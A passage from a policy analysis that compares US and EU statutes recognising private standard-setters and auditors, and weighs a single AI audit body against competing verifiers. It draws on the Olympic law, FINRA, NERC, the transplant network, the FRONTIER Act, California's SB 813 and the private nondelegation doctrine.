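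A rival can also apply to take over, but must do so within a year of the relevant Games. The Committee must then hold a public hearing within 180 days. Under the U.S. Code, the rival must show that it meets the criteria itself, and either that the incumbent does not or that the rival would do the job better. A governing body that has broken no rule can therefore lose to a stronger competitor. Within 30 days of the hearing, the Committee must keep the incumbent, put it on probation for a minor fault, certify the rival, or declare the position vacant. The loser can demand arbitration within another 30 days. The U.S. Code requires the arbitration hearing to be public, with at least three arbitrators unless the parties agree to fewer.

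In principle this puts some competitive pressure on a monopoly, but it would probably work less well for AI. A group of swimming coaches can set up a credible alternative to their governing body while that body is still recognised. A rival AI auditor would need security-cleared staff, expensive computing and experience with unreleased models, which it could hardly get without already having the job.

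Before 2020, the law provided that the Committee "may review" a governing body's status, but did not require it to. Congress made periodic reviews compulsory after finding that the Committee and USA Gymnastics had "fundamentally failed" to protect athletes from abuse. The Committee must now examine "all matters related to the continued certification" of each body, may attach conditions, and must send Congress a public summary. It must complete the first reviews by 30 October 2028 and repeat them at least every four years.

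The eight-year wait would be far too long for AI. Eight years ago, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. Even the four-year cycle looks slow for a body whose tests might change every quarter. But reviewing the organisation is a different job from reviewing its tests, and very frequent reviews would leave the body less time for audits.

Finally, Congress can end a governing body's status or dissolve the Committee's board by joint resolution. The U.S. Code supplies the wording, with a blank for the name of the governing body. This procedure adds little to Congress's power, because Congress could already do the same by passing a bill, and a joint resolution also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The prepared text mostly saves time and makes the threat more visible.

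The Olympic law has no public supervising agency. The Committee, which is also private, supervises the governing bodies. Congress receives the Committee's annual report, but a legislature can't check hundreds of individual decisions. This lack of public supervision is the main reason not to copy the law directly for AI, where a private body could keep a product off the entire national market.

### Bodies that Congress names and bodies that agencies choose

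The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 names a non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, and states that it is "recognized" as the body that develops national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the authority but had no part in choosing it, and the Act contains no procedure for the FTC to replace it.

Congress went further with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act makes the board a non-profit corporation and declares that it is not a government agency. Yet the SEC appoints all its members, and in a 2010 case the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes. So a statute that calls an AI audit body private would not settle how courts treat it.

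Companies hire accounting firms to audit their books, and the PCAOB registers those firms, writes their auditing standards and inspects their work. An AI version would inspect private laboratories hired by developers, so it would need fewer testers of its own. But the laboratories would still rely on developers for business, so the reliability of the audits would depend heavily on how often inspectors caught lenient laboratories.

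Other statutes set criteria and leave the choice to an agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations* (section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act), an association of brokers and dealers "may be registered" with the SEC. The SEC must first determine that the association has enough members, spread widely enough, to serve its purpose, and that it can carry out the law and enforce compliance.

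Section 15A allows the SEC to register more than one association. FINRA dominates because its predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007, and no general competitor has emerged since. The National Futures Association is also registered, but only for a narrow class of products. So FINRA, Hassabis's model for a single AI body, is not exclusive by law. If Congress copied section 15A and changed "brokers and dealers" to "AI developers", two groups of developers could each apply to register their own association.

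The law on electricity reliability does limit certification to one body. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) "may certify one" Electric Reliability Organization to write and enforce standards that keep the high-voltage grid running. The organisation must be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the grid, while giving them fair representation in choosing its directors. It must also allow public comment on draft standards. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006.

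Recognition can also be much narrower. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recognise accounting principles as "generally accepted" if they come from a private standard-setter that meets certain conditions. For example, most of its trustees must have had no recent association with an accounting firm. The SEC confirmed in 2003 that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) qualified. The FASB decides how companies must report a lease or a stock option, but it does not inspect or punish anyone. An AI statute could similarly have a private body write the test methods while someone else conducts the audits.

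Under Regulation 765/2008, each European Union member state "shall appoint a single national accreditation body". This can be a public authority or a private organisation formally recognised by the state; Germany's is a limited company. The body accredits laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, which compete with one another, but the regulation forbids it to compete with them. A small country that cannot sustain its own body can use another member state's. Some of these bodies may soon work on AI, because the EU's AI Act lets governments use them to assess the organisations that check high-risk systems.

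### Control over the private body's rules

The supervising agencies have quite different powers over the private bodies' rules. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change a rule, but some changes, including many administrative ones, take effect when FINRA files them. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

FERC can approve a reliability standard or send it back. It can order NERC to produce a standard on a subject, but it cannot write the text itself. It must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition. This division makes sense because engineers know more about voltage than commissioners do, but whether a standard keeps out new power companies is not really an engineering question. If the two disagreed, however, a standard could go back and forth between them for a long time.

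Similarly, the horseracing law originally let the FTC only approve or disapprove the authority's rules. After opponents challenged the arrangement in court, Congress amended the law in 2022 so that the FTC could also "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC must approve the PCAOB's rules in advance. The FASB's standards don't need advance approval, although the SEC can still write accounting standards itself.

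Congress can also exclude subjects from the private body's authority when it writes the statute. NERC's standards, for example, cannot force a company to build a new power station or transmission line. An AI law could allow standards on only a few dangers, such as the four that Amodei names, and rule out any standard on the political content of a model's answers. Without such a limit, a future board or administration could use a safety review to punish a developer whose chatbot it disliked.

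### The statutes side by side

| Body | Who recognises it? | Does the law require a single body? | Who approves its rules? | Who pays? | Who reviews its decisions? | How does recognition end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic and Paralympic Committee | Congress | Yes | The Committee itself, after public comment on constitutional changes | Mainly sponsors, broadcasters and donors | Arbitrators, for decisions about governing bodies | An Act of Congress; a joint resolution can dissolve the board |
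| National governing body | The Committee | No more than one per sport | The body itself, subject to the Committee's minimum standards | Members, sponsors and the Committee | The Committee and arbitrators | Revocation, replacement by a rival, or a joint resolution |
| FINRA | SEC | No | SEC; some changes take effect on filing | Member firms | SEC, then a federal appeals court | SEC can suspend or revoke registration |
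| Electric Reliability Organization (NERC) | FERC | Yes | FERC, which can approve or send back | Electricity users, through charges on suppliers | FERC, then a federal appeals court | FERC can rescind certification under its own regulations |
| Horseracing authority | Congress | Yes, by naming it | FTC, which can also modify | The racing industry, directly or through the states | An FTC administrative judge, then the FTC | An Act of Congress |
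| PCAOB | Congress | Yes, by creating it | SEC | Public companies and brokers | SEC, then a federal appeals court | SEC can restrict its work; only Congress can abolish it |
| FASB | SEC | No | The FASB itself | Public companies | The statute provides no appeal | SEC can recognise another body or write standards itself |
| EU national accreditation body | Member state | Yes, one per state | European standards set the main requirements | Mostly applicants; the state must ensure adequate resources | National appeal procedures, with peer reviews of the body | Member state must correct failures and can appoint another body |

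FINRA and NERC are the closest models for an AI audit body. Each writes rules, checks compliance and penalises violations under a federal agency that can remove it. NERC's statute fits a single AI body better because it allows only one such body and requires it to be independent of the industry, but FINRA's statute offers a faster way to change rules.

### What an AI statute would have to specify

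#### Who recognises the body

A bill could name the body or let an agency choose it. Naming it may be faster, but Congress would have to approve an untested board and bylaws, and only another Act could remove the body if it failed. If an agency chose the body, the bill would need to name the agency, list the criteria, and set a deadline for the decision. It should also specify what happens if no applicant qualifies, which is a real possibility because so few people can test a frontier model.

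Judging by the earlier statutes, neither method seems quick. The president signed the electricity law in August 2005, and the first standards became mandatory in June 2007, even though NERC had existed since 1968. The horseracing law named its authority in December 2020, but the safety rules took effect in July 2022 and the doping rules in May 2023. If an AI law passed in early 2027 and took as long, compulsory audits would begin in late 2028 or 2029. Hassabis's hope of a body by the end of this year was realistic only for the voluntary stage.

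#### Whether the law allows only one

A bill has to state explicitly that only one body may be recognised, as section 215 does, and define the field that body covers. The Olympic law allows one body per sport. An AI law could allow one body for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, each recruiting its own specialists, or it could give both subjects to the same organisation. It would also need to list which of the five audit jobs are exclusive. If only the recognised body may write standards but any qualified laboratory may run the tests, the result would be fairly close to the European system. The bill should also set out any exceptions. The Pentagon, for example, would probably object to a private body testing military models, and Congress could exempt those models much as it exempted armed forces competitions.

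#### Who approves the rules

The bill should say which rule changes need the agency's prior approval and which can take effect at once, and whether the agency may rewrite a rule or only reject it. It should also set a deadline for the agency's decision and say what happens if the agency misses it. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a proposed horseracing rule. If an AI body revised its tests every quarter under the same procedure, each version could spend two thirds of its quarter awaiting approval.

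FINRA, NERC and the horseracing authority publish their rules for comment, but Hassabis wants the AI body to keep its tests secret, which is a problem the older statutes did not have to solve. A bill could require the body to publish its standard while letting a few cleared agency officials approve the confidential test. Developers would then know what a model had to do but could not comment on how the body measured it. To be fair to developers, this arrangement would need some independent check on the tests.

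#### Who pays

The PCAOB charges public companies fees roughly in proportion to their market value. For an AI levy, spending on computing looks like a better base than revenue. A levy on revenue would have the same gap as a revenue threshold, because a laboratory with no products would pay nothing.

The number of companies paying matters more than the formula for dividing the budget among them. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single one can cripple it by refusing to pay. With about five frontier developers, an equal split would make each responsible for about a fifth of the budget. The bill would therefore have to make payment compulsory and let the supervising agency approve the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

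#### Who reviews decisions

A bill needs to name the reviewer and specify which decisions it can review and whether it looks at the evidence afresh or defers to the body. It also has to specify whether a decision applies during the review, which could determine what happens to the model that failed on day 24. Under the electricity law, a penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC. If an AI law treated findings the same way, the finding would take effect on day 55 at the earliest, so the developer could release its model on day 30. FINRA's disciplinary decisions can remain in force during an SEC review unless the SEC orders otherwise. Under that rule, the developer would miss its launch even if it later proved that the auditors had switched off the wrong filter.

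#### How recognition ends

The bill should list the grounds for withdrawing recognition and require periodic reviews. It should also allow milder penalties, such as probation or the loss of a single function, because an agency whose only penalty is withdrawal will usually not use it. FERC's regulations required NERC to assess its own performance after three years and every five years after that. For AI, a first review after two years would be more sensible, and the supervising agency should conduct it.

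The bill would also have to provide for the period after a body loses its status. If the Olympic Committee declares a vacancy, a sport can go without a governing body for a while, and the athletes can still train. If an AI law let models onto the market only with the recognised body's approval, a vacancy would block every new frontier model. Suspending the requirement would avoid that but let developers release models without review. A temporary successor, probably the supervising agency, would need legal authority to take over at once, along with the secret tests, the unfinished audits, and enough of the old staff to complete them.

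## One body or several: the case for and against exclusivity

Exclusivity means that only one private body performs a given public function. NERC has a legal monopoly, while FINRA has one only in practice, because no general competitor has registered. An Olympic governing body is the only one for its sport, but a rival can apply to replace it under section 220528 of the Olympic law.

Of these arrangements, only the Olympic law lets a rival demand a hearing and take over the body's role. That matters to the body's managers, though it would make no immediate difference to a developer that failed a test.

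Many arguments for "one body" turn out to support a single author of standards much better than a single auditor.

### The argument for one body

The case for a single AI audit body rests on four claims. Developers that could choose an auditor would choose a lenient one. Several bodies could not all hire enough people who know how to test frontier models. Each extra auditor gives thieves another place to steal from. And a model should face the same standard whoever examines it.

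Groups with opposing aims support the claim that experts are scarce. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes competing verifiers, sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become a verifier itself. Yet it estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, opposing a related bill, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Both sides had an interest in the outcome, but the limited record of outside assessments so far suggests they were right.

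Scarce specialists don't all have to work for one body, however. A virologist could subcontract for two audit bodies, which the FRONTIER Act in the House would allow. A monopoly could even shrink the supply, since a specialist who fell out with the only body would have to leave the field. The Chamber also used scarcity to argue against concentrating authority. When a later version of SB 813 gave control of the standards to a seven-member state commission, the Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field AI affects, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Most of that objection wouldn't apply to a body that covers only a few catastrophic dangers.

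The security argument for a single body is weaker than it looks. Suppose five auditors each serve one developer, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of suffering a serious theft. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, against 5 per cent for a single body with the same defences. But a theft from the single body would expose all five developers, while a theft from a small auditor would expose one. A monopoly would therefore make thefts rarer but much larger, and the average number of developers exposed would be the same, at one every four years.

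A large body could afford better defences but would also attract more determined thieves. The security case for a single body is much stronger when the alternative is several auditors that each have access to every developer, because each new auditor then adds to the total exposure.

The need for uniform standards is a good reason to have one body write them. If each auditor chose its own tools and number of test attempts, a pass would mean little. But several auditors can apply the same standards, just as many examiners can give the same driving test. They need a common method and someone to check that they follow it, which is roughly what the PCAOB provides for accounting firms.

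That leaves the claim about lenient auditors, which is the main reason to have only one organisation run the tests.

### What happens when customers choose their tester

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and the state limits what they may charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used data from about 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages to compare garages that had many competitors nearby with garages that had few.

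The garages with more competitors passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which helps explain their leniency. This leniency was illegal, but new garages seem to have used it to win business.

Because the limit on fees keeps garages from competing on price, they have more reason to compete on something else. AI auditors who set their own fees might compete partly on price, but a large developer would care far more about the result, since the fee is small relative to its revenue.

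Credit ratings are closer to AI audits, because the customers are large companies and the raters have reputations to protect. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agencies that rate them. S&P and Moody's dominated this business until Fitch grew, partly through mergers, into a substantial third agency. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, measured its share of ratings by industry and year from 1995 to 2006 and examined what S&P and Moody's did where competition was stronger.

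When Fitch's share was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical amount of variation), the two older agencies' ratings were higher by roughly a tenth to a half of a step, such as the step from A to A+. The ratings also tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well, so they contained less information. Higher ratings alone would not have shown this, because companies could have become safer.

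This result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries, which they concluded explained the original relationship. The emissions study is therefore the better evidence that competition can cause leniency, though garages are less like AI auditors than rating agencies are.

Competition has also brought in a stricter rater. A.M. Best was effectively the only agency rating American insurers for a long time, until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P demanded more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar rating. The insurers that bought a second rating were the stronger ones in each of A.M. Best's categories. They wanted a demanding rater because a good rating from it would distinguish them from weaker insurers in the same category.

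The effect of competition among auditors depends on why a developer wants an audit. A developer that wants to impress hospitals or banks might choose a strict auditor, since those customers would discount a pass from a lenient one. It has much less reason to do so if it legally needs a pass to release its model. The risk of developers shopping for lenient auditors would therefore grow considerably when Hassabis's scheme moved from its voluntary stage to its compulsory one.

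None of these studies compares competing testers with a permanent monopoly that has legal power over the companies it tests. They show the effects of giving customers more choice of tester, and a government can remove that choice without creating a monopoly, for example by approving several auditors and assigning one to each developer by lot or in rotation. A garage has much less to gain from passing a car if the result doesn't affect whether it tests that car again. Auditors would also have to be protected from losing money when they report a bad result, which depends on who pays them.

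### The argument against one body

If only one body audits frontier models, nobody can compare its results with another auditor's. Suppose it passes nine models in ten. Most of the models may be safe, or its tests may be weak, and a legislator would have difficulty telling which. If a second team tested some of the same models and found abilities that the first had missed, the supervising agency would learn something about the quality of both teams' tests.

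A monopoly's mistakes also affect everybody. If its cyber test misses one type of attack, every frontier model will go through the same flawed test, and developers will have a reason to fix only the problems the test detects.

A second auditor could catch dangerous abilities that the first misses. If two auditors each miss a dangerous ability one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in twenty-five. But real auditors read the same research and use similar tools, so their mistakes would overlap and the gain would be smaller.

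That gain, however, would require both auditors to examine the same model. Under most proposals for competing verifiers, each developer would hire only one. That would limit how far a flawed method could spread, but no individual model would get a second check.

Finally, a monopoly is hard to replace. It has the experienced staff and the records, and the industry has built its routines around it. An agency may know that the body is performing badly and still keep it rather than risk a period without audits. The American organ transplant system shows that this can last for years.

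### The transplant network

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 created a national network to match donated organs with patients, and required the government to contract with a private non-profit organisation to run the network. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) won the first contract in 1986 and every later one until Congress changed the law in 2023. It managed the waiting list, ran the matching software, helped write the rules on who receives an organ, and monitored hospitals and the regional organisations that collect organs.

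A federal health agency supervised UNOS's contract to run the organ transplant network and periodically invited bids, but rivals faced several obstacles. The 1984 law excluded commercial companies and limited the federal payment to a few million dollars a year. Patient registration fees provided most of the money. UNOS also owned the software, so a competitor would have had to buy it or build another system while thousands of patients waited for organs. The same people served on the boards of both the network and UNOS, so separating the two would have been awkward.

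A Senate Finance Committee investigation of the network, published in 2022, found that 249 recipients had developed diseases from transplanted organs between 2008 and 2015, and 70 of them had died. UNOS received 1,118 complaints about the regional organisations between 2010 and 2020, and the committee thought UNOS's oversight of them was far too weak. Government technology specialists had separately examined the software, found it outdated, and recommended breaking up the monopoly.

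In September 2023 Congress let the government divide the work among several contractors, including commercial ones, and removed the cap on payments. The following year, the agency hired another organisation to support a separate board for the network and several companies to plan improvements. UNOS kept running the matching system in the meantime, and the change in the law had not made its experience or software easier to replace.

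The network has also had successes. American surgeons performed more than 42,000 transplants in 2022, a record at the time. The monopoly did not cause every problem, since the supervising agency could have been tougher and a divided system could also have missed infections. But the case is good evidence that periodic bidding does not make a monopoly replaceable if the incumbent owns what a successor would need.

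Congress also kept a single transplant network. With two competing waiting lists, two patients could be promised the same heart, so a common list and common rules make sense. The software, the board and the inspections could still have separate providers. Two teams can test copies of the same AI model at once, so the case for a single auditor is weaker than the case for a single waiting list.

Outsiders can judge a monopoly's performance if they can measure its results independently. In 2020 the federal agency that runs Medicare began judging regional organ procurement organizations, each a monopoly in its area, partly on death records, which show how many potential donors they missed. Few comparable records exist for judging AI audits. If a model never helps anyone make a pathogen, that might be because the audit worked or because nobody skilled enough tried.

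### Designs with several bodies

#### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out the best-known design with several regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

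For self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum rate of serious crashes and compare each regulator's clients against it. The regulators could use quite different methods, and within a year or two the crash figures would show which methods worked. Leniency would be a poor long-term strategy because it would show up in the figures.

The design works less well for rare disasters. A regulator with useless tests for biological weapons might have a perfect record for ten years, and its licence would look secure until a disaster happened. To discover the problem earlier, the government would have to judge the quality of the tests itself, which would require many of the experts it had hoped to leave to the market.

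#### Ball's private governance

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies, and a developer that chose to follow one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

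Ball recognised that developers might look for the easiest standards. Under his plan, the government could revoke a body's licence for negligent oversight of a developer, and every developer under that body would then lose its legal protection, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a body with reckless clients.

The design makes clever use of the developers' self-interest, but revocation would harm companies that did nothing wrong. If one body supervised three of the five leading developers, the commission would face great pressure to forgive its failures. The design could therefore recreate the problem of a monopoly that nobody dares dismiss, even though the law would still allow competitors.

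#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, comes closest to turning these ideas into federal law. As introduced, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on the largest spenders. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes two upper tiers. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while the thresholds for a "very large" one are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

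A large developer would write its own safety plan and hire a competent outsider each year to check that it was following the plan. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan was good enough. A new official at the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, contains several protections against lenient verifiers. An applicant for a licence would have to submit its benchmarks and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once hired, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad report from the government. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. If it gave that work to a different IVO, the same model would get a second check.

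The strictest protection is that Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified did not reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to carry out. That should encourage an IVO to record its concerns, but it might also lead it to record every concern it could think of, because a long list would protect it better than a short and useful one.

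Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether they do, since one might give great weight to the model's value in medical research and the other to a small chance of a terrible attack. Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each IVO would propose its own methods, so passing one IVO's assessment would not always mean the same as passing another's.

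Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and argues that competition would reward good verifiers. He says no developer would want an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. This is probably true, but a developer might also avoid one known for being strict. King relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent leniency, so his case depends on whether Commerce could recognise poor work before it led to a disaster.

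King also points to gaps in the bill's coverage. A company that had spent far more than $10 billion but earned almost nothing would not count as very large, because it must meet both the revenue and spending tests. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing. King would let either money test trigger the heaviest duties, let the department lower the computing threshold too, and preferably add tests of what a model can do. These sensible changes would be just as useful in a law with a single auditor.

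Perhaps five or six companies would need an IVO, so if three IVOs divided them equally, each would have about two clients. Losing one over a harsh report could cost an IVO half its income. Section 5 of the bill would not stop a developer from switching IVOs after a bad report, though Commerce could restrict this in its licensing rules.

There might be no competition at first. The duty to hire an IVO would start once Commerce had licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If only one organisation qualified, it could become a monopoly in practice because it applied first. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entry. Congress would learn from these reports if competition was lacking, but it would need to pass another law to take any step the licensing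 rules did not allow.

An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A first order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Because the IVO could not keep a model off the market itself, developers would have somewhat less reason to look for a lenient IVO than if models had to pass an audit before release.

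Fathom (2026) praised the bill's competitive market but wanted the government to have more ways to make a company close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. Such powers would make the IVOs' reports more useful and give developers more reason to care which IVO wrote them.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package might reach the House floor in December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

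#### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is trying a small number of verifiers before deciding whether to make the arrangement permanent. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described a pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection could approve up to five entities to check compliance with state AI and data privacy laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that the governor signed the wider law, SB 5. BABL AI, an audit firm that could benefit from such work, says section 33 of that law lets the department approve up to five IVOs. A Fathom press release instead places the pilot in a separate bill, HB 5222, and describes it as voluntary.

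Five verifiers would allow some comparison, and a state agency could still watch them all closely. The pilot would be most informative if the department had several verifiers examine the same product without seeing one another's results. Broad agreement would ease the worry that competing verifiers apply different standards. If each verifier examined only its own clients, the department would find it hard to tell a strict verifier from one with worse clients.

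#### Specialised bodies under separate agencies

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, would divide the work among specialised private bodies, each handling a different type of risk and answering to a separate government agency. The body for cyber risks, for example, could answer to an agency that already deals with network security, and the body for biological risks could answer to a health agency.

Giving each type of test to a single body, supervised by its own agency, gives each supervisor a better chance of understanding what it supervises. It also prevents developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, because a developer cannot take its cyber test to the biology body. Each body would still have a monopoly, but a small one that is easier to replace than one large organisation would be. If the cyber body performed badly, the biological tests could continue while the agency supervising cyber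 tests found a successor.

The boundaries between several bodies would be hard to draw. No existing agency is an obvious fit for deception and loss of control, and an automated attack on a laboratory would involve both biology and computer security. Several bodies would also each need access to every frontier developer, and the security objection is strongest against that arrangement. If each of three bodies had a 5 per cent chance of a theft that exposed all five developers, the average exposure would be three times that of a single body.

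### How California's SB 813 changed

California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney, was originally much like Ball's plan but became much milder. Amendments changed its supervisor more than once and removed its protection from lawsuits. The governor signed the final text on 9 September 2026, and it became chapter 179 of that year's laws.

| Version | Who would oversee the private assessors | Effect of a good assessment in a lawsuit |
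|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| Later in 2025 | Attorney General | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove |
| January 2026 | A new AI standards and safety commission | The presumption is gone |
| June 2026 | A commission within the state's consumer agency | No protection |
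| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The court may consider the audit, but it does not settle the case |

The March 2025 version of the bill would have required the Attorney General to designate at least one "multistakeholder regulatory organization" to certify AI products. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a designation would have lasted three years, and the organisation would have audited its own independence. The Attorney General could have rejected the organisation's plan but not changed it. If a certified model caused significant harm, the Attorney General could have revoked the designation.

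A certificate would therefore have been very valuable, and the state would have had few ways to correct a lenient organisation before someone was hurt. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree about liability, both opposed the bill. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version replaced the full defence with a presumption of reasonable care.

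The January 2026 text dropped the presumption and introduced the commission. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) places the commission under the Government Operations Agency. By June, the bill had moved it to another agency and given it two kinds of standard to write. Ordinary auditors would have used the basic standard to test whether a system complied with state law, and the IVOs would have used the more demanding one to test whether it did substantially better than the law required. The Chamber then raised its objection about the seven members and asked whether the commission's standards would go through the usual public rule-making process.

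The final law has no commission and does not limit the number of IVOs. The chaptered text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

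The law does not require anyone to use an IVO or get an audit in order to develop or operate an AI system in California. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. That rule prevents a developer from paying extra for a favorable result, but the developer could still switch to a more lenient IVO the next year, as the New York motorists did with their garages.

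*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the voluntary framework as a first for the nation. The framework is quite modest compared with the bill McNerney introduced. Since an audit brings no legal protection and the law doesn't require developers to pass one, a developer's main reasons to use an IVO are to reassure customers and to have some evidence if it ends up in court. A developer might therefore prefer a strict verifier, as the stronger insurers did.

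The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors must avoid relationships that could impair their independence and may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case for enforcement.

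An agency that admits any number of auditors needs enough staff to supervise them. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recorded an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register. The upper figure equals the entire annual budget of the federal office that tests AI models. The estimate covers much more than frontier AI, but it shows that supervising a market of auditors would not be cheap.

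### One author of standards, several auditors

The evidence supports having one body write the standards and final test methods. Developers would then be unable to choose easier rules, and one organisation could employ enough specialists to revise the tests quickly. It would probably be better to have two or three teams run the tests, as long as the developer did not choose between them. The recognised body could assign the teams and sometimes have two of them test the same model. This could fit Hassabis's proposal, which calls for outside auditors to help the single body.

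With about five frontier developers, there would not be enough work for many audit teams. Shortages of staff and time would limit second checks more than money would, so the body could reserve second checks for disputed results and the most dangerous model abilities.

The statute should also give the government the right to use the tests, software and records, so that another organisation could take over. UNOS's long tenure suggests that this would do more to make the body replaceable than giving rivals a right to apply for its role. A rival could gain experience by running some of the audits, which would fix the main weakness of copying the Olympic procedure.

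A second team could repeat the cyber test on the model that failed on day 24, this time with the missing filter switched on. If the model still broke into the network, the developer would have little basis for disputing the result. If the filter stopped it, the supervising agency would have evidence that the original test did not represent the product, and the developer would not have needed to seek out a more agreeable auditor.

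## Delegated authority: how much power a private body may lawfully hold

Even if a second test confirmed that the model that failed on day 24 is dangerous, a private body would need lawful authority to keep it off the market. American courts limit that authority through the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private parties from exercising government power without adequate public control.

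Judges infer this rule from several parts of the Constitution, since no clause states it. The clauses that give legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president are reasons to have a public official in charge, and the guarantee of due process is a reason to stop companies from regulating their own competitors. An AI audit body would have to satisfy both concerns.

### The coal and railway cases

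In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set working conditions for all of it. If producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half the country's miners agreed on maximum hours, the other producers had to follow that limit. The Court objected that private businesses were making rules for companies whose interests often conflicted with theirs.

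Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and the producers only helped.

Hassabis's plan to have AI developers help design the first tests is probably lawful, as long as a public agency can change them. If developers proposed a cyber test and a federal agency decided whether to adopt it, the arrangement would look like the one the Court upheld. But it would look much like the one the Court struck down if five developers voted on the test and the result bound a sixth.

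A later case involved Amtrak, the national passenger railway, which runs mostly on track owned by freight companies. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, and those standards could lead to penalties for freight companies that delayed passenger trains. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, either could request binding arbitration. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the law in 2013 because the agency couldn't overrule Amtrak.

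The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government. But when the case returned to the D.C. Circuit, that court struck down the law again. Amtrak competes with the freight companies for use of the track, so the judges thought letting it help regulate those companies violated due process. They also objected to the law's method for choosing the arbitrator. In 2018 they removed the arbitration clause and let the rest stand, since the agency could then refuse any standard it disliked.

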